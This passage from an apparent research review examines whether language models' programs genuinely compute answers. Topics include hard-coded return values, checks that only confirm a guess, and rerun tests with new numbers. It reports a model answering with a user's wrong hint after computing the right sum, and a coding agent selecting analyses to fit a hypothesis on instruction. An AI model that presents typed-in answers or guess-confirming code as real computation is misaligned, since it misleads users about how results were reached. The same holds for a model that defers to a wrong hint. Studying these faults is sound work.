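Newer models can also reach the right result and then abandon it, as GPT-4o did with the geography students. In a prose example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 was asked how much Maria spent on five apples and then three more at $2 each, and was given 19 as a hint. It correctly calculated $10 and $6, noted that the user had calculated 19, and answered 19. Unlike the explanations in Turpin's experiments, this one at least mentions the source of the wrong number.

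*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write and run code by adding plausible but wrong advice to tasks from six existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix real software bugs, the advice pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. These tasks had no final value for a program to reproduce, so the drops measure how often bad advice led to a failed repair, not how often a model wrote code to fit an answer.

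Running code sometimes helped the models overcome misleading advice. In a separate test on the same bugs, Wu and colleagues instructed them always to follow the advice, but the models still solved 50.2–60.6% of the tasks by running tests and correcting their work. This may be partly because a failed software test is harder to misread than a decimal that has to be matched to a fraction.

The closest parallel to the geography example comes from data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT 5.5, each analysed the same international survey data in 20 runs. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3.

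The researchers then told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code now found support in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5. Claude Code's statistical estimates barely changed, with the share significantly in the hypothesised direction going from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Its interpretation of them changed more. It quoted a rule, set before the analysis, for what would count as support in 10 of its 20 conclusions with the neutral prompt, but in only 2 with the new instruction.

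Claude Code was following an explicit order, whereas nobody told GPT-4o to prefer the suggested option. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt closer to a hint, which told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which is well within chance, and the average estimates hardly changed. But with 20 runs per condition, an effect as small as GPT-4o's 5 points would change the verdict in only one run.

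## Programs with the answer typed in: Program of Thoughts on 30 benchmarks

Even when nobody has suggested an answer, models also write programs that skip the calculation. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with Program of Thoughts, the program-aided method from 2022. On problems that suit code, over 50% of the programs that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote had a hard-coded answer. By comparison, 6.3% had syntax errors, and 11.5% returned the wrong type of value, for example a number where the question asked for a letter.

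### Which problems and programs counted

Stein and colleagues used 30 sets of questions. Twenty-three came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the other seven covered images, family relationships and competition mathematics. They tested Gemini-2.0-Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, the last of which reasons at length before it responds.

A hard-coded answer is a fault only if a program could have computed it. To identify the problems where this was possible, a language model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each problem without trying to solve it, including whether a known deterministic procedure exists and whether the work is repetitive enough to automate. A problem counted as algorithmic if at least eight answers were a clear yes. All the multistep arithmetic problems met this standard, but none of the questions about sarcasm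 did. In 17 of the 30 benchmarks, most problems were algorithmic.

A program counted as trivial if its return value was typed into it. A language model also made this judgement, by checking whether the code used the data in the question to compute the answer. Its instructions were fairly lenient, since they allowed reasoning that applied to only one question, such as a decision tree with its branches fixed in advance. Many inferred steps would therefore pass, and finding them requires labelling the code line by line.

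The next table gives the percentage of Program of Thoughts programs that did non-trivial work. The rest include programs with hard-coded answers and programs with other faults.

| Task | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about faulty tables | 99.4% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Object counting | 98.1% | 66.2% | 93.1% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 73.8% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Boolean expressions | 65.6% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
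| Board-game rules | 5.0% | 81.2% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 1.9% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Family relationships | 0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Average of all 17 algorithmic sets | 46% | 59% | 54% |

Gemini was therefore not unusual. All three models wrote many programs that did little or no work, though often on different tasks.

### Counting objects in the comments

One of the published examples comes from CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple coloured shapes. The question is how many large things are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown matte ball. The program starts by setting two counts to zero. The model then worked through the picture in comments. It noted two large objects in front of the cyan one, a blue metal sphere and something yellow and metal, and one large object behind the brown ball, the blue sphere again. Then it overwrote both zeros by hand. In condensed form,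 with a last line that fits the reported output, the program was:

```python
in_front = 0
behind = 0
# comments: two large objects in front of the cyan one,
# one large object behind the brown ball
in_front = 2
behind = 1
print(in_front + behind)      # prints 3
```

The correct answer is 1, because the question asks for things that meet both conditions and the blue sphere is the only object the comments mention twice. But the model kept only the totals. If it had stored the objects by name and had the code find the overlap, it would have got 1 from the same observations.

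The 2 and the 1 are inferred steps, because the program still has to combine them, but Stein and colleagues class the program as trivial. Their category is therefore slightly broader than programs with the final value typed in. Only 15.5% of the CLEVR questions counted as algorithmic, so most programs of this kind would fall outside the main figure.

### A loop that rejects trivial programs

Stein and colleagues' remedy, which they call Per-Instance Program Synthesis, works as follows:

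1. Before attempting the question, the model estimates ten probabilities, such as the chance that its first program would run correctly. A small classifier uses these to choose between code and a chain of thought.
2. If the choice is code, the model extracts the relevant facts as structured data, such as a list of the objects in a picture with their colours, sizes and positions.
3. The model writes a function that takes this data as its argument and returns the answer. The prompt tells it not to simply return the answer or do all its reasoning in comments.
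4. An interpreter runs the function, and a language model looks for faults, including a failure to use the data.
5. If there is a fault, the model reads a description of it and revises the function, the data or both. It can do this up to 30 times, and if no version passes, the last one stands.

The number of trivial programs fell by up to 75.6%, syntax errors by up to 86.8%, and wrong return types by up to 49.2%. If just over half the programs were trivial to begin with, a 75.6% reduction would still leave about one in eight trivial. Part of the fall may come from the first step, because a model that answers with a chain of thought writes no program.

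For the picture question, the model listed five objects with estimated positions and wrote a function to count the large ones between the brown ball and the cyan object. This is a condensed version:

```python
objects = [("green", "large", 0.1), ("blue", "large", 0.4),
           ("yellow", "large", 0.6), ("cyan", "small", 0.7),
           ("brown", "large", 0.5)]

def solve(objects):
    x = {colour: pos for colour, size, pos in objects}
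    return sum(size == "large" and x["brown"] < pos < x["cyan"]
               for colour, size, pos in objects)

print(solve(objects))         # prints 1
```

The function computes the correct answer from the data, but it may have been right by luck. The numbers are x coordinates, and in the second published example the program uses x for both "to the right of" and "behind", which are different directions. It counts the yellow object here, whereas the comments in the first program put only the blue sphere in both places.

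A model could also use the data to introduce an answer it had already chosen. The model estimates the positions itself, so if it had already chosen 1 as the answer, it could pick positions that give 1. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this step is faithful.

A fixed script can find trivial programs with less effort. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) used one in *CodeSteer* to score code's complexity from features such as loops, searches and numerical work. They also found that GPT-4o often wrote code with hard-coded answers. But complex code can also have nothing to do with the question. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) describes 792 methods that ran a question's number through a loop of arithmetic and returned the result as the answer, without using the question's contents. A detector for typed-in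 constants found 1,843 in the same study but could not find these methods, because their code calculates the number it returns. Stein and colleagues' test, which checks whether the code uses the data in the question, should catch them.

### What the small gain in accuracy suggests

If hard-coded answers were mostly wild guesses, replacing them with real computation should make a model much more accurate. Stein and colleagues checked this on the algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. For the questions where their method had corrected a fault in a Program of Thoughts program, they compared accuracy before and after the correction. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

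| Fault corrected | Questions | Gain in accuracy | Extra correct answers, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answer | 1,138 | 5.2 points | 59 |
| Wrong return type | 297 | 16.8 points | 50 |
| Syntax error | 200 | 20.0 points | 40 |
| Placeholder code | 194 | 7.2 points | 14 |

Hard-coded answers gained the least per question, although they were so common that correcting them added the most correct answers overall.

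The comparison with syntax errors is somewhat unfair. A program with a syntax error doesn't run, so its accuracy starts at zero, and a gain of 20.0 points means that the corrected programs were right on only about a fifth of those questions. A program with a hard-coded answer may already be right. The gain of 5.2 points suggests that the hard-coded answers were, on average, only slightly less accurate than the ones the new programs computed. This would make sense if the model had often reasoned its way to the answer before typing it in.

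The average gain of 5.2 points could also mean that the new programs weren't very good. On the bracket-matching task, the share of Gemini's programs that computed an answer instead of hard-coding it rose from 1.9% to 90.0%, but its accuracy fell from 8.1% to 5.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini, that share rose from 6.9% to 95.0% and accuracy rose from 17.5% to 50.6%. The average can combine large improvements on some questions with losses on others. The method also changed how the model read the question and how many attempts it had, among other things, so the gain isn't purely the effect of removing hard-coded answers.

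Computing the answer matters most when the model's own answer is wrong. In the experiment by Amonkar and colleagues, none of the 19 hard-coded programs that came after a wrong answer in the prose gave a correct result. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after a wrong answer, 32% gave a correct result. All 26 hard-coded programs that came after a right answer passed, so testing only the output could not have identified them as hard-coded.

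### Why models type answers in

Stein and colleagues' main explanation is that the task doesn't require the program to compute anything. Programmers usually test code on several inputs, so a function that always returns 7 soon fails. A Program of Thoughts program takes no input and runs once, for one question, so if the answer is 7, a program that only prints 7 meets every requirement.

Some problems also don't suit code. No formula can determine whether a remark is sarcastic, so the model has to judge, and the program can only output that judgement. On the sets where most problems were not algorithmic, Gemini scored 19.9% with a chain of thought and 16.6% with Program of Thoughts. When Stein and colleagues made it use their loop for every question, it scored 15.1%. These scores are harmonic means, which a few very low results pull down sharply. For such questions, a typed-in answer is a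 harmless formality, and pressure to write real code can make the result worse.

Whether code helps also depends on how well the model can program the solution. In the *CodeSteer* experiments, GPT-4o got 8% of large multiplications right in prose and 100% when instructed to write code. On Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the same instruction lowered its score from 52% to 32%, even though a program can solve these problems completely.

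Stein and colleagues' results for individual tasks don't fit well with another explanation, suggested by the experiments on prose, that models hard-code answers when they can already solve the problem without code. On average, 38% of Gemini's programs did real computation on the five algorithmic tasks where it did best with a chain of thought, and 41% did on the five where it did worst. It wrote almost no real code for bracket matching, although it got only 11.9% of those questions right in prose. Habit may matter as much as ability, since on the board-game questions GPT-4.1-mini wrote real code 81.2% of the time and Gemini 5.0%. Accuracy in prose is only a rough guide to whether a model had settled on an answer before writing code, so these results don't rule out the prediction about backward programs.

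### A typed-in answer is not necessarily an early one

A model can derive an answer properly and still type it into the program. In an example from Amonkar and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had to plan a meeting with Robert in San Francisco. It worked out in prose that leaving Nob Hill at 10:58 and travelling for 17 minutes would mean arriving at 11:15, and that a two-hour meeting would end at 1:15. It then wrote a program that printed this itinerary as four fixed sentences. The model had probably committed to the plan before it began the program, so this is a good candidate for a backward program, even though the model had properly calculated the plan first.

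In the CLEVR program, the reasoning is inside the code. The two zeros at the top may mean that the model had not yet counted anything and settled on 2 and 1 partway through the program. Or a model that had already chosen 3 may have written them out of programming habit. The finished program would look the same in both cases. o4-mini reasons before it responds, so it could have a complete solution before it writes the first line of code. Stein and colleagues' count combines all these cases. Separating them would require an early-answer test just before the program and, for programs like the CLEVR one, further tests between lines.

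Amonkar and colleagues' models usually stated a complete answer in prose before writing code, but only 47 of the 1,791 programs that ran (2.6%) were hard-coded. All 47 were Python programs by gpt-oss-120b, and 40 of them came from one set of meeting-planning problems. Several differences may explain why this rate is lower than Gemini's, which was over 50%. Amonkar and colleagues used newer models, chose only problems that suit code, told the models to leave the solving to the program, and had a separate label for programs with only part of the solution typed in. Counting hard-coded answers in their experiment would have missed nearly all the cases in which a model had an answer early.

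Removing hard-coded answers doesn't necessarily stop a model from deciding early. When Amonkar and colleagues added a warning against working out the answer first, the number of meeting programs with hard-coded answers fell from 40 to 0 with one wording and to 1 with another. The number that fixed part of the plan in advance rose from 11 to 15 with the first wording and fell to 7 with the second.

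Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with labels such as "Person1" and "T1", and the program received the real values only when it ran, so the model couldn't type in a meeting time it had never seen. The model wrote 97% less text solving the problem in prose, with no loss of accuracy. They tried this only on two sets of scheduling problems, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the question. For the CLEVR question, one model might write the counting function from the question alone, while another lists the objects in the picture without seeing the function.

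## Math programs that skip the calculation

Stein and colleagues' check of whole programs would miss many inferred steps. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) looked for such steps by labelling mathematics programs line by line in *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*. They released the study in April 2025 as *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* and retitled it in July. In the April version they sort programs by whether they are "grounded" in a mathematical method, while in the July version they describe reasoning as sound or unsound.

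Al-Khalili and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and three small open models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2. They took competition problems from MATH-500, which Scalena and colleagues also used, and school word problems from ASDiv, leaving out the simplest ASDiv problems and keeping types such as simultaneous equations and common multiples.

### Four labels for a line of code

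A line counts as transcription if it copies a number or a relation from the question, and as processing if it works on those values to get closer to the answer. It counts as inference-time computation if the model, while writing the line, did a step that the code should have done. A line that stores or returns the final answer counts as the result. A line can have several labels, and comments have none.

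The annotators often disagreed when they labelled whole programs. They agreed much more often on single lines, so they labelled those and used a fixed rule to turn the line labels into a label for the program. Two annotators independently labelled 50 programs this way and agreed on 93% of the lines and on all 50 programs.

One of the published examples is a problem about greeting cards, for which StarCoder2 wrote "lcm = 340" (for least common multiple) and returned it. With the labels as comments, the program is:

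```python
def solution():
    lcm = 340                 # inference-time computation, result
    return lcm                # result
```

It contains no transcription and no processing. For comparison, take a constructed problem with the same answer. Cards come in packs of 17 and envelopes in packs of 20, and a shop wants the smallest equal number of each. This program calls a library function:

```python
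from math import lcm

def solution():
    cards = 17                # transcription
    envelopes = 20            # transcription
    total = lcm(cards, envelopes)     # processing, result
    return total              # result
```

An example from the annotation guidelines falls between these two. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one of which is twice the other. The program sets x to 4 and y to 8, then calls a library function on them. The 4 and the 8 are inferred steps, because the model solved the equations itself and used the code only to compute the divisor.

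The label "inference-time computation" is slightly broader than "inferred steps." In another example, two boards have a total length of 10, and one is 2 longer than the other. The program finds the length of the shorter board by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. That line counts as inference-time computation because the model rearranged the equations itself, even though it didn't type in an intermediate value and the formula works for any two boards.

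### Six classes of program

The line labels determine which of six classes a program belongs to.

| Class | What the program does | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the method it needs | Yes |
| Primitive | Uses basic arithmetic, because the problem needs no more | Yes |
| From scratch | Writes out a method that a library could have supplied | Yes |
| Brute-force | Tries every possible value | No |
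| Disorganized | Goes through incoherent steps | No |
| No logic | Returns a result without the steps that lead to it | No |

StarCoder2's card program has no logic, and the version with the library call is conceptual. A program that solves the problem in its comments and then returns the answer also counts as having no logic.

In the April version, the share of ungrounded programs on ASDiv was 7% for Qwen2.5, 14% for GPT-4o-mini, 26% for GPT-4, 29% for StarCoder2 and 43% for Llama 3.1. Programs with no logic made up 16% of StarCoder2's total. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini were also the only models that Al-Khalili and colleagues prompted without worked examples, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

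These figures say how often models did without a recognised mathematical method. They are too high as an estimate of how often models skipped the calculation, because they include brute-force search. A brute-force program for the card problem would look like this:

```python
n = 1
while n % 17 != 0 or n % 20 != 0:
    n += 1
print(n)                      # prints 340
```

The brute-force loop finds the 340, and nothing in it depends on the model having known the answer, so it shouldn't count as a sign of a backward program. Al-Khalili and colleagues object to brute force because they wanted to know whether models use mathematical knowledge. It accounted for 20% of GPT-4's programs and 26% of Llama 3.1's, and without it the two models' ungrounded shares fall to 6% and 17%. By contrast, more than half of StarCoder2's ungrounded programs had no logic at all.

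Al-Khalili and colleagues repeated the test on MATH-500 for three of the models. The share of conceptual programs fell by half, while the shares of brute-force programs and programs with no logic roughly doubled. The increase in brute-force programs is unsurprising, since harder problems can be expected to lead to more searching. The increase in programs with no logic fits less well with the experiments on prose, in which models settled on an answer early for easy questions and late for difficult ones.

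When GPT-4o-mini wrote a program with no logic for a MATH-500 problem, it often solved the problem in the comments first, so it may not have had an answer until partway through the code, as with the CLEVR program. StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 often returned an answer straight away. On a hard problem, a model might do that because it already has the answer, or because it can't write the program and has to guess.

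### Inferred steps in programs that failed

Al-Khalili and colleagues also examined 20 programs written by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 to find out why the primitive class did badly on ASDiv. Nine belonged in another class, two had copied the question wrongly, and one had failed only because the answer key was wrong. In the other eight, the model had worked out a step itself, got it wrong, and used the wrong result in the rest of the code.

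Eight in 20 is a large share, but only of the failures in a single class. A program with a correct inferred step usually returns the correct answer, so a search for errors would have missed it. The count therefore shows that inferred steps cause errors in these two models, but not how common those steps are.

Models may also learn the habit from the prompt. StarCoder2's prompt for MATH-500 included a worked example about a game with a six-sided die. The example's program hard-codes the probability of rolling a composite number as 1/3 instead of counting the faces. This counts as inference-time computation under the annotators' rules.

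### Correct answers with no working

Typed-in answers again did better than wild guesses would. For most of the models, programs with no logic were about as accurate as programs that call a library, or more so:

| Model | ASDiv, conceptual | ASDiv, no logic | MATH-500, conceptual | MATH-500, no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5% | 85.7% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 63.6% | not tested | not tested |
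| Qwen2.5 | 91.5% | 100% | 48.6% | 62.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 48% | 61.5% | 10% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 35.7% | 57.5% | not tested | not tested |

Al-Khalili and colleagues conclude that StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 try to memorise answers without solving the underlying problems. They warn against reading much into the ungrounded programs from the GPT models and Qwen2.5, because there were few of them. The models could have recalled the answers, since both sets of problems were public years before these models came out, but the scores don't establish that they did.

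The main difficulty is that the two columns for each set cover different problems, because StarCoder2 chose when to type in an answer. If it did so mostly on problems that were easy for it, those programs would score well even if it had never seen the problems before. For example, it could multiply 17 by 20 for the greeting-card problem without having memorized that problem.

Conceptual programs also scored low for a reason specific to them. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 from StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 and found that 18 used the wrong concept and two miscopied the question. Part of StarCoder2's gap on ASDiv therefore comes from its poor use of libraries. StarCoder2 hardly ever called a library on MATH-500, so the 10% figure is based on few programs.

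The 46.1% is still surprising, because StarCoder2 got no more than 25% right in any other class on MATH-500, and many of its programs with no logic gave the answer without any working, even in the comments. Mental arithmetic seems a less likely explanation for competition problems than for school ones, so recall may have played a part. One test would be to have StarCoder2 write a full program for each problem whose answer it had typed in. If it solved those problems at a similar rate, they were probably easier. If it did much worse, recall would be more likely, and the programs that only return those answers would be good candidates for backward ones.

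### How well the classifier found them

An automatic classifier produced the shares for whole sets. Al-Khalili and colleagues labelled 300 ASDiv programs by hand, trained a decision tree on 210 of them, and tested it on the other 90. The tree counts features such as function calls, imports, arithmetic operations, loops, and unused variables, but doesn't interpret the code.

The tree matched the annotators' classes on 81% of the 90 test programs. With written descriptions of the classes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini matched them on 73%. The difference is about seven programs, so it isn't strong evidence that the tree is better overall.

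The tree's advantage was clearer for programs with no logic. It found 68% of those the annotators had identified, while o3-mini found 37%. o3-mini tended to mistake lines that copied the question for real work. When the tree labeled a program as having no logic, it was right 91% of the time. If these rates held for StarCoder2's programs, the true share with no logic on ASDiv would be about 21% rather than 16%.

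One program looks for a page number that is a multiple of both 4 and 13. It calculates 4 * 13 and includes a comment saying that the two numbers have no common factor. The annotators labeled it "no logic," but the tree labeled it "disorganized." Neither label fits perfectly. The program does multiply, but the model had to decide that multiplying is enough, and it made that important decision outside the code.

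Al-Khalili and colleagues trained and tested the tree on ASDiv, so its error rate on MATH-500 could be different. They also read programs from MATH-500 and confirmed that many had no logic. The increase is therefore probably real, but "doubled" is approximate.

### Running the program again with new numbers

A rerun test, like the change from 38 bottles to 50 in the juice problem, doesn't need a classifier. The experimenter changes the numbers in the problem, makes the same change wherever the program copied them, and runs the program again. If the cards now come in packs of 18 and the envelopes in packs of 24, the right answer is 72. The program with the library call and the one with the brute-force loop both return 72, while StarCoder2's program still returns 340. A program that multiplies the two pack sizes, as in the page-number example, returns 432.

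The test also finds inferred steps, as it did with the juice packs. If the total in the divisor problem is 18 instead of 12, the right answer is 6, but the program still returns 4 because none of its lines holds the total.

A program that passes must contain a method that works for more than one case, though the model may still have chosen the answer first. A program can also fail even if the model had no answer in mind when it wrote the code. Suppose 36 children each need a pencil and pencils come in boxes of 12. A program that divides 36 by 12 correctly prints 3. With 40 children it prints 3.33, but the children need 4 boxes. The model left out the rounding because the original numbers didn't need it.

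Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) ran a related, larger experiment in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*. They used 1,121 problems from GSM8K and 268 from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, plus 8,214 versions with new numbers that needed the same method. Six models solved them both in prose and by writing programs. Because the models wrote a new program for each version, the experiment tested whether they could solve the changed problem, not whether their first program still worked. It is still relevant to recall, since an answer remembered from the original problem would usually be wrong for the new version.

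The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the numbers changed.

| Model | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, program | MATH, prose | MATH, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 13.2 | 32.2 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.9 | 13.5 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 14.1 | 44.6 | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.7 | 14.5 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
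| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23.2 | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, models lost less accuracy with programs than with prose. If the programs had only presented answers that the models would have given in prose, the losses should have been about equal, so at least some programs were probably doing useful calculation. Qwen3-8B is weak evidence for this because it solved only 70.0% of the original GSM8K problems with programs, compared with 93.7% in prose, and so had less accuracy to lose.

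Some of the lost accuracy comes from errors in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the key is wrong for about 8% of the changed GSM8K problems and 17% of the changed MATH problems, so even a perfect solver would appear to lose about that much. They report, however, that removing the faulty problems changed the gaps only modestly.

Failure to round was another large cause, as in the pencil example. In a separate run, Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.4 points on GSM8K when it wrote programs. Automatically rounding its answers where the problem called for a whole number recovered 6.9 of those points. In those cases the program had done nearly all of the calculation but left out the final rounding.

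Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct programs for GSM8K problems. Before training, the model solved 431 problems in their original version but got at least one changed version of each wrong. Training cut this number to 212 or 213, depending on whether the training problems kept their names and numbers or replaced them with variables. The number of problems it got wrong originally but solved in some other version fell from 167 to 87. However, changing the numbers still lowered accuracy by about 13.7 points, compared with 14.4 before training. On some problems, the model now made the same mistake in every version. Consistency across versions therefore suggests that a model uses a fixed method, but that method may be wrong.

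A newer model lost far less accuracy on similar problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM8K problems and on a version of each with different names and numbers. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% when it reasoned in prose and from 97.2% to 95.5% when it wrote a single program. The number of problems it solved in the original version but not in the changed one did not differ significantly between the two methods.

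Claude can't have recalled many of its correct answers, because it did almost as well when the numbers were new. But it could have worked out some answers without code and typed them in. Kutakh started each response with the first line of a Python function, which kept Claude from reasoning in prose first, but scored only the value the function returned.

The difference from Zhou's results probably comes more from the problems than from the models. With programs, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 94.6% and 96.8% of the original GSM8K problems, close to Claude's score, and then lost 14.5 and 19.8 points. Errors in the answer key and problems that now needed rounding would explain much of the drop.

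Changing the numbers works best on problems like these, where one method fits any values. Zhou and colleagues point out that solutions to harder competition problems, such as those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, often rely on a special relationship between the given numbers. The same method may not work for other numbers, so even a program that properly solved the original problem could fail when rerun with new ones.

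## Code that checks a guess instead of solving the problem

Some programs never produce an answer. The model proposes one in prose, and the code only tests it. Suppose a model has to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. It guesses 23 and runs a confirmatory check:

```python
guess = 23
print(guess % 3 == 2 and guess % 5 == 3)      # prints True
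```

The guess meets both conditions, but it isn't the smallest number that does. A search from 1 upward finds the right one:

```python
n = 1
while n % 3 != 2 or n % 5 != 3:
    n += 1
print(n)                      # prints 8
```

The two programs contain the same conditions and are about the same length. The search would print 8 whatever number the model had guessed. The check prints True for 8, 23, 38 and every fifteenth number after that, so it would confirm any of these guesses.

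### How much a passed check is worth

A check that misses part of the question can still be good evidence if few wrong guesses pass it. Suppose a model makes 100 guesses, 60 of them are right, and all 60 pass the check. If half of the 40 wrong guesses also pass, 80 guesses pass in total, and 75% of those are right. If only 2 of the 40 pass, the total is 62, and about 97% of those are right.

In general, let p be the probability that a guess is right before the check, and q the probability that a wrong guess passes. If right guesses always pass, the probability that a guess is right once it has passed is:

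$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

When q is 1, this equals p, so the check adds nothing, although a reader still sees a program that printed True.

The value of q depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. In the remainder problem, one number in 15 meets both conditions, so a wrong guess caused by a random slip would pass about 7% of the time. But the question asks for the smallest such number, and a larger one that meets both conditions would always pass despite being wrong.

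To catch both, the code must also try every smaller number:

```python
def fits(n):
    return n % 3 == 2 and n % 5 == 3

guess = 23
print(fits(guess) and not any(fits(n) for n in range(1, guess)))   # prints False
```

This program does as much work as the search, so guessing first saved no work. The same is often true when a question asks for the largest, the smallest or the total number of something. Guessing first makes more sense when a short test can fully confirm the answer. For example, a model asked to split 8,051 into two smaller factors can guess 83 and 97 and multiply them to confirm the answer, whereas finding them from scratch takes a search.

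### Answers that come before the call to Python

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied why some models with tools cost so much more to run than others. They gave 13 open models a Python interpreter for mathematics problems and web search for other questions. One reason for the extra cost was confirmatory tool usage, their term for when a model works out the answer itself and then runs code to check it.

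Their example comes from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model from Alibaba, on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The problem asks how likely she is to have won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. The model counted 115 winning draws in prose, only one of which wins the grand prize, and got 1/115. It tried the method on a smaller lottery, went over the counts again, and then wrote a program to verify them. In condensed form, the program was:

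```python
from math import comb
two = comb(4, 2) * comb(6, 2)         # 90 draws with exactly two matches
three = comb(4, 3) * comb(6, 1)       # 24 draws with exactly three
four = comb(4, 4) * comb(6, 0)        # 1 draw with all four
print(four, two + three + four)       # prints 1 115
```

This program does calculate the result, so a search for hard-coded answers wouldn't find it. It would also have caught a slip in the multiplication. But it reuses the formulas from the prose, and a wrong formula would have given the same wrong count twice. A more independent check goes through all 210 possible draws and counts the matches in each:

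```python
from itertools import combinations
jen = {1, 2, 3, 4}
matches = [len(jen & set(draw)) for draw in combinations(range(1, 11), 4)]
print(matches.count(4), sum(m >= 2 for m in matches))     # prints 1 115
```

Su and colleagues measured how common the pattern is in a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, on MATH-500. Using a simple rule, they classified 81% of its attempts as giving an answer or a final value before calling Python. The rule doesn't cover what the program did next, so the program may still have solved the problem from scratch, as most did after an early answer in the experiment by Amonkar and colleagues. The model might also have dropped its early answer if the program's result had been different.

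The model may have run some of these checks because it was instructed to. The sample prompt in Su and colleagues' paper requires the model to verify all calculations with Python before it gives a final answer. That prompt is for WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from many subjects, not for MATH-500. If the mathematics prompt had a similar rule, the 81% would partly measure how well the model follows instructions.

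Qwen3-235B also seems to call code by routine rather than in response to doubt. The Instruct version averaged 1.02 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 1.10 on the much harder 2025 examination, while the Thinking version averaged 1.02 and 0.93. A model that checked its work when it was unsure would presumably make more calls on harder problems. An instruction to verify can't fully explain why both versions average about one call, because gpt-oss-120b had the same prompts and went from 2.6 calls to 6.3.

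Attempts with an early answer cost 1.77 times as much as those without one. Su and colleagues express cost in units of one token of input that the model reads:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i \left(R_i + \gamma\, L_i\, W_i\right)$$

In each turn i, R is the number of tokens the model reads before it writes, L is the length of the text so far, and W is the number of tokens it writes. The constant γ, about 0.0016 for the two Qwen3-235B models, converts writing into the same unit as reading. The formula assumes the model must reread everything after each call. Suppose a model reads a 500-token problem, writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, runs a check, and writes 200 tokens to report its answer. The first turn comes to about 5,400 units and the second to about 8,600. A check that follows long reasoning therefore adds many units to the total, even if its code is short.

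Attempts that used more resources also tended to be wrong more often. But after Su and colleagues controlled for difficulty, the correlation between resource use and accuracy was only −0.04, which is too weak to show whether the checks helped or hurt.

Another of their examples shows a check that could not have failed. Qwen2.5-7B had to find the largest possible real part of an expression involving a complex number. A sign error led it to the square root of 324² + 504², where the 504 should have been 432. It then simplified this root incorrectly to 108√31 and ran:

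```python
import math
max_value = 36 * 3 * math.sqrt(31)
max_value                     # prints nothing
```

The program has no print statement, so the interpreter returned nothing. The model answered 108√31 anyway, but the correct answer is 540. Su and colleagues present this as a model that hasn't learned to use Python properly, but a print statement wouldn't have exposed the error. The program contains only the model's final expression and none of the numbers from the problem, so it would have printed 601.3 however the model had arrived at that expression, which means q is 1 in the formula for a passed check.

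### Agents that run code on every question

A model may choose an answer before writing code and still need the code to support it. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how much code adds in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open systems that answer questions about images. Both write programs that crop or enlarge an image, or do a calculation, and then read the result. In one case, a system had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. Its program loaded the photograph and displayed it unchanged. A model without tools answered the question correctly on its first try.

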